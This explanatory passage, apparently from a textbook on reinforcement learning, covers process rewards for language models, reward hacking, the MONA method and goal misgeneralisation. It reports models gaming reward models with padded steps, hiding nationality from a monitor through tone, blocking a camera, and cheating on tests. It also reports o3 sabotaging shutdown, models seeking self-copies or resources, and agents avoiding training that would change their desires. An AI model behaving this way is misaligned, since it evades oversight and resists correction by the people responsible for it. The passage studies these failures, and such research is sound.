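Some people object to negative signals out of concern for the agent. If the agent can feel a penalty, a design that keeps the penalty on until the agent completes a step works by causing distress, possibly over millions of training episodes. The essayist Brian Tomasik argued in 2014 that even simple reinforcement-learning programs deserve a very small amount of moral concern. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it might also create suffering on a large scale.

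The usual reply is that a signal can function as fear without anyone feeling afraid. The fear model in intrinsic fear is a classifier, and the program multiplies its output by λ and subtracts the result from a number. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise stress that the emotions they found in Claude do not imply any subjective experience. This reply removes one reason to believe that the agent suffers, but it does not show that the agent cannot suffer. It will not reassure someone who thinks that a feeling is just a state with the right functional role.

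The objection is harder to state because subtracting 1 from every reward in an endless task does not change the best policy. If the sign of the reward determined how the agent felt, two agents that behaved identically could have opposite experiences. If disappointment mattered instead, meaning a reward below what the agent expected, a constant penalty would leave the agent no worse off once it had learned to expect the lower rewards. Its temporal-difference errors would be the same as without the penalty.

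If the task continues after the step, a cautious designer could replace a continuous alarm signal with the equivalent one-time bonus and optimistic starting estimates. This addresses an objection to negative numbers with almost no downside, but changing the sign does nothing for the agent if the objection is to the process those numbers produce.

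## How are intermediate rewards used to train language models?

A language model that solves a problem in writing is an agent in the same sense as the one looking for the key. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds more text. Researchers can treat each token or each line of working as one action.

Suppose a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h, and the model has to find its average speed. It writes four steps:

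1. The first 60 km take 2 hours.
2. The average of 30 and 60 is 45.
3. The second 60 km take 1 hour, so the whole trip takes 3 hours.
4. The car covers 120 km in 3 hours, so its average speed is 40 km/h.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The model receives 1 because 40 is right, and would have received 0 for 45. A process reward scores each step separately.

### One reward for the whole answer

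The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model made 16 attempts at each question and a program checked the answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then gave each attempt the figure

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation,

with the average and standard deviation taken over the 16 attempts. If four attempts are right, each of those gets about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the car problem, the pointless second step therefore gets as much credit as the third.

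If all 16 attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 85% of the time when the model answers a question correctly in 1% of attempts, and about 7% of the time when it succeeds in 15.6% of them. R1-Zero's average score on the AIME, a competition for strong school students, was 15.6% before this training and 77.9% after it, so outcome rewards can work when the model already succeeds occasionally. DeepSeek also tried outcome rewards on two smaller models, but they failed to improve meaningfully and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

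R1-Zero received a reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags, weighted equally with the reward for a correct answer, but none for the quality of that reasoning.

### Early comparisons

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school math word problems. Both produced similar rates of correct final answers, but models needed feedback on their steps, or a learned imitation of it, to get the steps right.

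In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to hard maths problems. They trained a process reward model, a program that scores steps, to predict these judgements. When the model picked the best of many solutions to a problem, its choice was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers.

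Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training a model to earn higher scores turned out to be much harder to do well.

### Three meanings of a step score

In the 2023 study, people judged whether each step was correct. Such labels are expensive, so later researchers produced scores automatically. They had a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counted how often it got the right answer. This score measures how likely the model is to succeed after the step, whether or not the step helped.

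Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward should be the change in the chance of success. Suppose that chance is 0.3 before the model writes anything, 0.6 after the first step of the car problem, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The second step is true, but it makes the model more likely to answer 45. The rewards are:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward if the step is correct | Reward equal to the chance of success | Reward for progress |
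|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Only the progress reward discourages the second step. A reward equal to the chance of success gives that step 0.5, mostly because of the step before it.

The three rewards also respond differently to repetition. If the model repeats the first step ten times before moving on, and its chance of success stays at 0.6, it earns another 10 for correctness, 6 for the chance of success and nothing for progress.

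### Progress rewards and potentials

A progress reward has the form of a potential-based shaping reward, with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. The rewards for the first three steps therefore add up to 0.9 − 0.3, the chance of success after those steps minus the chance at the start. If the potential ends at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards for the whole solution add up to 0.7 or −0.3. Potential-based shaping usually sets the final potential to zero in both cases. Ending at 1 or 0 instead adds a second copy of the outcome reward, which favours the same answers.

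But Setlur and colleagues do not let all of these rewards flow back to earlier steps. They credit step a in state s with

Q(s, a) + αA(s, a),

where Q is the learner's chance of success after the step, A is the progress the step made and α sets the weight on progress. The final outcome flows back to every step through Q, while each step gets credit only for its own progress.

This matters when a good step occurs in a failed attempt. Suppose the model takes the first step of the car problem correctly but then wrongly answers 45. If the first step were also credited with later progress, its progress credit would be 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, as if it had been a mistake. When it is credited only with its own progress, it gets 0.3. The model can therefore learn a useful first step before it has learned how to finish the problem.

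If A is calculated from the learner's own chance of success, it adds nothing to training, because standard methods already compare each action with the learner's expected result. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure the success of a second model, called the prover, which finishes the solutions.

A very strong prover does not help, because it can finish the solution from almost any step, good or bad. Suppose a good step raises one model's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. If the prover makes four attempts with that model and keeps the best, its chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, a larger gain of 0.25. With 32 attempts, its chance rises from 0.97 to more than 0.99, a gain of only about 0.03. In experiments that used the scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked best.

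The prover can also cause training to favour the worse step. Suppose the learner's chance of success is 0.8 after one step and 0.7 after another, while the prover's chance falls by 0.1 after the first and rises by 0.2 after the second. With α = 1, the credits are 0.7 and 0.9, so the worse step gets more credit. The 1999 guarantee of policy invariance does not cover this method, and Setlur and colleagues' analysis requires that the prover and the learner not disagree too much.

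Setlur and colleagues used progress rewards to train Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. Automatic step scores had previously improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both learners, even though each soon outperformed it.

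Progress rewards also kept the model's attempts more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model solved fewer problems after training on outcome rewards than it had before reinforcement learning, but it solved more after training on progress rewards.

### Padding

Adding up step scores can ruin training. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on competition maths with an outcome reward plus the scores of a process reward model. The model was less accurate than one trained on the outcome reward alone. It had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of just one word or an emoji.

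In one answer about a number sequence, the first five steps were sensible, and the process reward model scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consisted of words such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. Even these low scores added to the total, because any score above zero does. The return for the answer reached 146.42, so an outcome reward of 1 had little influence.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the five sensible steps would earn 0 and "ready" would earn −0.78. The other rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model adds. Both made training more stable on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

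The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another form of process reward, the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. A step rated at 0.98 receives about −0.02 and one rated at 0.13 receives about −2. Since no step receives a positive reward, padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise its total.

A step reward that is never positive has the opposite weakness, because a model can avoid losses by writing very little. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which maths models either added many correct but unnecessary steps or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate.

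Some designers check directly for padding in a model's reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for one calculus problem whose answer is 117. The right answer earns 1, the known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and any other answer earns a score for its steps. Models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit, so a judge also checks for circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 if the model loops without reaching the right answer. This reward covers only one problem, and the designer already knows which mistakes to expect on it.

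### Scoring an answer by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to adding up the step rewards. They propose judging a solution by its worst step instead, as researchers often do when they use process reward models to choose between finished solutions.

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, so the third is wrong. The returns from each step onwards are:

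| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

With the sum, even the mistake has a positive return, and every extra step with a positive score raises the returns of the steps before it. Under the worst-step rule, the mistake lowers its own return and the returns of the steps that led to it. Steps after the worst one get a return of zero, and an extra step can never raise the minimum.

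Cheng and colleagues found that summing the scores made training collapse after 25 updates. Their process reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the language model learned to plan and never solve anything. By update 80 its average score on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for over 200 updates. The best version from each training run scored:

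| Starting model | Before training | Outcome rewards | Step scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

In the last column, only a tenth of the training problems had outcome rewards. With step scores, the Qwen2.5-Math models also needed about 30% as many updates as with outcome rewards to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

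The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from one test of 40 problems. Without that test, all three trained versions of this model average between 45 and 46. On the other two models, combining the rewards still beats outcome rewards by more than 3 points without that test, so the benefit there looks more reliable.

The worst-step rule delayed gaming of the scores but did not stop it. Around update 270, the model trained with step scores alone began to give replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without information about whether anything follows. Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent this.

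Checking answers can also fail. In a run with both kinds of reward and doubled step scores, the checker accepted some long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

DeepSeek gives three reasons for not using process reward models in its large-scale training. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

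Cheng and colleagues' results support the last objection, at least when nothing checks the final answer. The second objection applies less to progress rewards, which don't require judging correctness, although a prover still has to finish many partial solutions.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it cautions that its own failures with them do not rule out the approach. Its decision to train without step rewards is good evidence that a capable model can learn to solve maths problems without them, but a program can check the answers to those problems, and the model sometimes gets them right even at the start of training.

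### Rewards for agents that take many turns

The case for step rewards is stronger when a language model works as an agent, for example by searching websites or operating software over many turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the agent receives a reward only at the last token it writes in the task. It might make 50 tool calls before then. If it succeeds, methods such as GRPO give a wasted search the same credit as the search that found the answer.

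DeepSeek's first two objections are also weaker for these tasks. A tool call is a natural step, and the software's response often shows whether the call achieved something. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses this feedback to detect milestones without a learned reward model or human labels. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, a milestone might be picking up an object or finishing heating it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it is a move to a page closer to the right product. The method splits each attempt into segments at the milestones and shapes the rewards within each segment.

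Milestones that the software detects are harder to fake than sound reasoning. But an agent could still repeat a milestone to collect its reward again, for example by putting a cup down and picking it back up, so the designer has to prevent this.

*TRACE* (2026) applies the idea of progress to tool calls. It estimates the chance of reaching the right answer before and after each call and credits the call with the difference. If the chance starts at 0.3 and is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 after three successive calls, the second call receives a reward of −0.1 even though the attempt is going well overall. On long search tasks, agents trained this way began improving earlier and converged faster than agents trained on the outcome alone.

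Other methods divide the final reward more carefully among the steps instead of adding rewards for them. In 2025 Lang Feng and colleagues compared actions that different attempts took in the same state. Suppose two attempts reach the same page of search results, then one opens the right product and succeeds while the other opens the wrong one and fails. The comparison credits the choice of product rather than the identical steps before it. Feng and colleagues reported gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop.

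*MileGPO* (2026) also changes only how the training method estimates credit, and needs no labels for individual steps. It attributes its gains to calibrating the credit for intermediate steps rather than spreading credit from milestones indiscriminately. Because these methods add no new reward, an agent cannot earn more reward by collecting milestones. People may therefore be able to get much of the benefit they seek from step rewards without using them, if the agent sometimes succeeds.

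### Approval in place of later reward

All of these methods let the final outcome influence earlier steps, which is a problem if an agent can obtain a good outcome by cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer judges how useful it will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives that judgement as reward. Training then favours the action with the highest

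r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is any immediate reward for the step. No later reward flows back, as if the discount factor were zero. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues designed this method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a reward that a later action collects. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards in three settings.

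In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but ignored whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then programs that did little more than pass them. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards, but its programs did better on those tests.

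In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an identical English teacher's with suspicion, and the monitor almost never objected. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced the model's performance, which shows that its decisions depended on them. The swap made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

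In the third setting, an agent had to push one block into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that considered enough future steps learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

These experiments show that the method can prevent cheating that nobody has detected. But each of the language model's tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a toy problem. The researchers also prompted the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this prompt affected how it explored and learned. How well the method works for an agent making 50 tool calls is still unknown.

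### How this differs from ordinary shaping

Farquhar and colleagues call approval a kind of reward shaping, but MONA differs from ordinary training because it ignores later rewards when training the model on each step. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and lead to a program that earns 0.5, while simple tests earn 0.8 and lead to a program that earns 1. Ordinary training adds the rewards, which gives 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.8 for simple ones, so it favours the simple tests. MONA counts only the reward for the tests, 0.9 or 0.8, when it trains the model to write them, so it favours the thorough ones.

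Potential-based shaping would not help here, because the best policy under the task's reward is to write simple tests, and shaping would preserve that policy. Policy invariance protects the designer's goal only if the task's reward matches that goal. MONA is designed to change the best policy, and whether the change is an improvement depends on the overseer's judgement.

Rewarding an agent for value is also safer when the agent ignores later rewards. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the rewards learned from human choices kept a far-sighted agent at the subgoal. An agent that considers only its next step would move on to the goal, because the learned reward there is slightly higher. The overseer's estimates still have to rank the steps correctly.

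The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when it does in the loan task, by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as approval for the rewritten application. The cheating came back because the model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its text. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards have the same weakness, since they also come from another model's attempts to finish the task. This weakness does little harm in maths, where a program can check the answer, but it would matter wherever the agent can influence how its result is judged.

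### What the agent gives up

An agent trained with MONA earns less measured reward than an ordinary agent, almost by definition, and some of the lost reward would have come from useful behavior. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to produce this move, because an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct cheating in those systems.

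The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Training can also reward the model for making its steps look better to the overseer than they are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are often easier to spot than a plan spread over several steps, so a designer should choose steps small enough to judge accurately.

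As a compromise, a designer can let each reward reinforce actions up to a fixed number of steps earlier and use approval to account for consequences beyond that. In the camera task, researchers added noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. When the approval was very noisy, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, but it blocked the camera if it looked too far ahead. It still did the task as intended over a range of intermediate distances.

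## Does the agent come to value the subgoal for its own sake?

A designer can get the reward right and still end up with an agent that pursues a subgoal when it no longer helps. Suppose the agent on the seven squares earns 1 for reaching the exit and nothing for anything else, and it trains until it fetches the key every time. Someone then removes the door. The exit is now four steps from the start, so walking straight there gives a return of 0.73, while an agent that still goes for the key first gets 0.48.

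If the reward function rewards the subgoal, as when a learned reward mixes reward with value, the agent scores well and the reward function is at fault. In the example above, the reward function is correct but the agent scores badly on it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation still acts competently but pursues a goal other than the one its reward function specified.

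### Money, virtue and the sea

People come to want things for their own sake that they first wanted only as a means. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that money is worth only what it will buy, yet people often want to have it more than they want to spend it. He thought the same had happened with power, fame and virtue, and he welcomed it in the case of virtue because other people can rely more on someone who cares about doing right for its own sake.

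In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" to describe how a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then persist without it. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker and no longer needs the work, but he still longs for the sea.

These stories do not show that the original motive has gone. A miser may hoard because money makes him feel safe, in which case the money is still a means. The banker may miss his old friends. Finding out requires taking away the original goal and seeing whether the person or animal still pursues the means.

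### Spoiling the food

Psychologists test this with a procedure called outcome devaluation. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats got the lever back, those that no longer liked the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the others.

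Pressing the lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing brought something nasty. Without the food, a rat could press less only by combining two things it already knew: that pressing had produced these pellets, and that it no longer wanted them.

After long training, rats can keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets, one for each press, pressed less after he put them off the food. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats he had not put off the food.

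Insensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of training. It develops more easily in rats when the lever yields a reward only after unpredictable intervals, so that extra presses gain them little. Rats that choose between two levers for two different foods can stay sensitive even after long training. The evidence on people is mixed. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that after three days of practice, people kept pressing a button for a snack after eating their fill of it. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce such habits.

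When a rat presses a lever for food it won't eat, the sight of the lever may simply be triggering the movement, so the pressing doesn't show that the rat has come to want to press. A better sign that a means has become an end is that the animal will learn something new to get it. John Parkinson and colleagues tested this in 2005. They paired a cue with sugar, made the sugar repellent, and then let rats work for the cue alone. The rats still learned the new response. This suggests the cue had become more like money in Mill's example, which people come to want for itself, although it may have kept its value only because the rats had not yet had a chance to learn that it was no longer worth pursuing.

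### The same test on artificial agents

An artificial agent that plans will stop pursuing a subgoal as soon as it learns that the final goal has lost its value, but one that relies on stored value estimates will continue. It will likewise keep fetching a key after someone bricks up the door that the key opens.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan used these two kinds of learner to explain the rats' behavior. Their simulated animal had both, and the one with less uncertain estimates took control. Early in training this was the planner, because it made better use of a few experiences. With practice the stored estimates became reliable, while the planner's errors still built up over several steps. The simulated animal therefore stopped pressing if the food was spoiled early in training, but kept pressing if it was spoiled after long training. Even after long training, it stopped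 going to the food tray, because that took only a very short plan.

If this account is right, the early steps in a chain of subgoals are the first that the agent pursues independently of the goal. Planning is least reliable for these steps, so they are the most likely to end up controlled by stored estimates.

An agent can also pass the devaluation test and still fetch a useless key. In 1993 Dayan described a learner that stores how often it expects to visit each later state and multiplies those numbers by the rewards there. This agent adjusts at once if the exit loses its reward, but not if someone removes the door, because its stored expectations still come from the old layout. A subgoal can become useless in either way, so a designer needs to test both.

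### More keys than chests

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested whether a neural network would keep pursuing a subgoal it no longer needed. Their agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. It picked up keys by touching them and opened chests the same way, using up one key per chest. It received a reward for each chest it opened, but none for picking up keys.

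The agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. It then ran in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen. Its average return in these mazes was much lower than in training. Koch and colleagues say it learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests now and then.

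Pursuing keys was a good strategy in the training mazes because keys were scarce and chests were plentiful, so an agent that looked for keys would soon run into a chest. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they gave it something to aim for more often than the rewarded event did. Sparse reward is also why designers add shaping rewards, so this failure may be most likely in the tasks that most need shaping. The experiment doesn't test whether a bonus for keys would have made the failure worse.

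The detours reduced the agent's return only slightly as long as it had time to finish. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a 40-step detour for a useless key reduces the return from the last chest by about 4%. Even if the agent had kept learning in the new mazes, so small a loss would have been a weak training signal against the detours.

This test is looser than the one on rats. The agent had never seen a maze with spare keys, so it had never had a reason to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. It may have lacked that skill, in which case looking for keys was the best it could do with what it had learned.

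### How many exceptions an agent needs

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on two kinds of maze. One had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the other had 10 keys and 3 chests, which left spare keys. They varied the share of training mazes with spare keys from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the agents only on mazes with spare keys.

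Under ordinary training, the agents went on overvaluing keys until about 10% of the training mazes had spare ones. Seeing such mazes occasionally was not enough because failing in rare mazes barely lowers the average return. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of mazes have spare keys, an agent that does perfectly everywhere else loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it fails completely in those. Training rarely brings an agent's average return closer than that to the best policy's. The researchers prove that if the share of such mazes is no larger than the gap training leaves, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can count as good enough.

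The proposed remedy is to train the agent more often on mazes where it has high regret, meaning a large difference between the best possible return and the return it gets. A second program searches for these mazes. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in mazes full of keys, so it trains on more of those mazes. In theory, an agent that comes within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also be within that margin of the best return in any mixture of the mazes.

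Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return, which is difficult. One version of the method estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze. In mazes with few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so this estimate was too low and made the regret look small. With this estimate, the more flexible of two regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training in the key task. When a separate program solved each maze exactly, the same method worked at every nonzero share of mazes that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

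The method also needs a way to produce the rare mazes and a reward that is correct in them, and a designer who has not thought of spare keys may provide neither.

Two related experiments used a platform game in which a coin normally lay at the far right of the level. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, their agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It did this less often when the coin had been placed at random in a small share of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The end of the level was where the coin happened to be, not a step towards reaching it, so the experiments with keys are better evidence about subgoals.

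### Where the goal would be

Koch and colleagues also examined the internals of the agent that ran past the coin. As in the actor-critic account of avoidance, one part of the agent, the critic, estimated values and another, the actor, chose actions. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

The researchers then changed the game so that the agent could walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that pursued high estimates would have stopped there or come back. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

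The critic assigned high value to the wall, the actor moved right, and the reward was for the coin, so there was no single thing that the agent as a whole wanted. Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behaviour, and they do not assume the goal is stored anywhere. By that standard, the agent in the maze did value keys for their own sake. It is a separate question whether it would also have learned a new action to get them, as the rats in Parkinson's study did for their cue.

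### What reward does to an agent

There are three main accounts of what should happen when a subgoal stops being useful.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a highly intelligent agent that reasons well about means and ends has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He says this does not apply to subgoals, which the agent will routinely change as it learns more. He also avoids calling subgoals "drives", since people file their tax returns to avoid trouble and need no urge to file them.

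An agent like this stops pursuing the key as soon as it learns that the door is gone. But some subgoals, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal. If the agent keeps pursuing one of these after its situation changes, that is no sign that it has come to value the subgoal for its own sake.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the robot's routines for spotting rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. The robot might later find out what the button does, but it would have no reason to seize the button, because thoughts about it played no part in earning the earlier rewards.

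Turner mainly argues that agents will not come to want reward itself, but his reasoning also applies to subgoals. Reward at the exit strengthens both the routine for fetching the key and the routine for leaving, and nothing in that process marks fetching the key as only a means. He also points out that selecting for success selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is always the only red object, training cannot favour an agent that seeks the goal over one that seeks red things. In the training mazes, finding keys accompanied success in much the same way.

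A common objection is that an agent that understands its training could earn more reward by aiming at it directly, so training should eventually produce such an agent. Turner replies that, by the same argument, evolution should have produced people who aim to pass on their genes, but it produced people who want food and friendship. He limits his claim to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, without planning from a model. He has since conceded that language models already know about reward from the text they learned from, so reinforcement learning might strengthen thoughts about reward early on. He treats this as a question for experiments.

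Byrnes, who proposed that pride rewards the first steps of a long plan, thinks that brains do not sharply separate final goals from instrumental ones. He gives the example of taking out his phone. At first he did this only because he wanted to check Twitter, but after enough repetitions he began doing it without knowing why. The action had picked up some of the value of what usually followed, and his brain then treated it like anything else he wanted.

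Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a brain-like agent that learns facts and desires separately. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what a person believes but not what they want. Similarly, learning that the door is gone would correct the agent's beliefs but leave its desire for the key in place. The desire would fade as the agent found that the key brought nothing.

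None of the three discusses this particular agent, but their accounts imply the following:

| Account | When the agent learns that the door has gone | After more training without the door |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | It drops the key | No further change |
| Byrnes | It still has some desire for the key, which other desires may outweigh | The desire fades |
| Turner | It depends on which computations earlier rewards strengthened | Reward strengthens going straight to the exit |

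These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different agents. Bostrom assumes an agent that works out its subgoals afresh, and a lightly trained rat behaves somewhat like that. A heavily trained rat behaves more like the agents in the other two accounts. The agent in the maze fits those accounts too, but it had no opportunity to learn in the new mazes, so we don't know whether its pursuit of keys would have faded. The remaining disagreement is about how much a very capable agent would still rely on tendencies it learned from past rewards.

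### When the agent protects the subgoal

If the agent does come to value a subgoal for its own sake, Bostrom's argument about final goals then applies. An agent that wants keys, and understands that further training will remove that desire, has a reason to avoid the training.

As a mild human example, Byrnes says he has never smoked because he does not want to acquire a desire for cigarettes. An agent could similarly protect its current desires by avoiding situations that would change them, or by altering its own learning process. Byrnes considers this a very strong default for capable agents but not a certainty, since people are often content to find their desires have changed with age.

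Whether this is bad depends on what the agent wants. Byrnes notes that an agent with good desires might protect them from later corruption in the same way, much as Mill hoped people would hold on to virtue. If a designer corrects every desire until it matches the reward, the agent will exploit every error in the reward. If the designer stops earlier, the agent keeps desires that depend on what it happened to learn first.

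### Language models

These tests are harder to run on language models, because the models can often give a plausible reason for pursuing a subgoal. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues gave models tasks in which the models might pursue goals such as copying themselves or gaining access to more resources. They found more of this behaviour in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning for reasoning than in models trained mainly on human preferences. But the two groups also differ in other ways, including capability, and a model might seek resources only because it expects them to help with the task.

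In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported an experiment in which models worked through a series of maths problems and were warned partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged it in only 7 of 100. Palisade suggested that training on maths and coding problems may have rewarded models for getting round obstacles, which is the kind of effect one would expect from Turner's account.

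Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous, since o3 had also been told to finish the problems. When they specified that shutdown took priority, o3 stopped resisting. This suggests that o3 had resisted shutdown to finish its task. Palisade later reported that some newer models still sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to.

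A devaluation test would help here. The experimenter could tell the model that the remaining problems no longer count, then announce the shutdown. A model that resists only to finish the problems would let the computer shut down. If it still resisted, it would be acting from habit or from a desire to stay on, and whether it found new ways to prevent the shutdown would help to tell these apart.

In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz, Turner and colleagues had a model write programs under a prompt that encouraged cheating on the tests. They discarded every program that cheated and trained the model on the rest, without the prompt. The model then cheated more often than it had before training. The reasoning that came with the remaining programs still included discussion of cheating, which the training had apparently strengthened. The model was imitating selected examples, not undergoing full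 reinforcement learning, but the result is direct evidence that approving only good results can strengthen unwanted reasoning behind them.

Anthropic researchers found in the same year that what an action means to the model can also matter. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work elsewhere. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear. The reward was the same in both cases, so a designer could not have predicted the model's later behaviour from the reward function alone.
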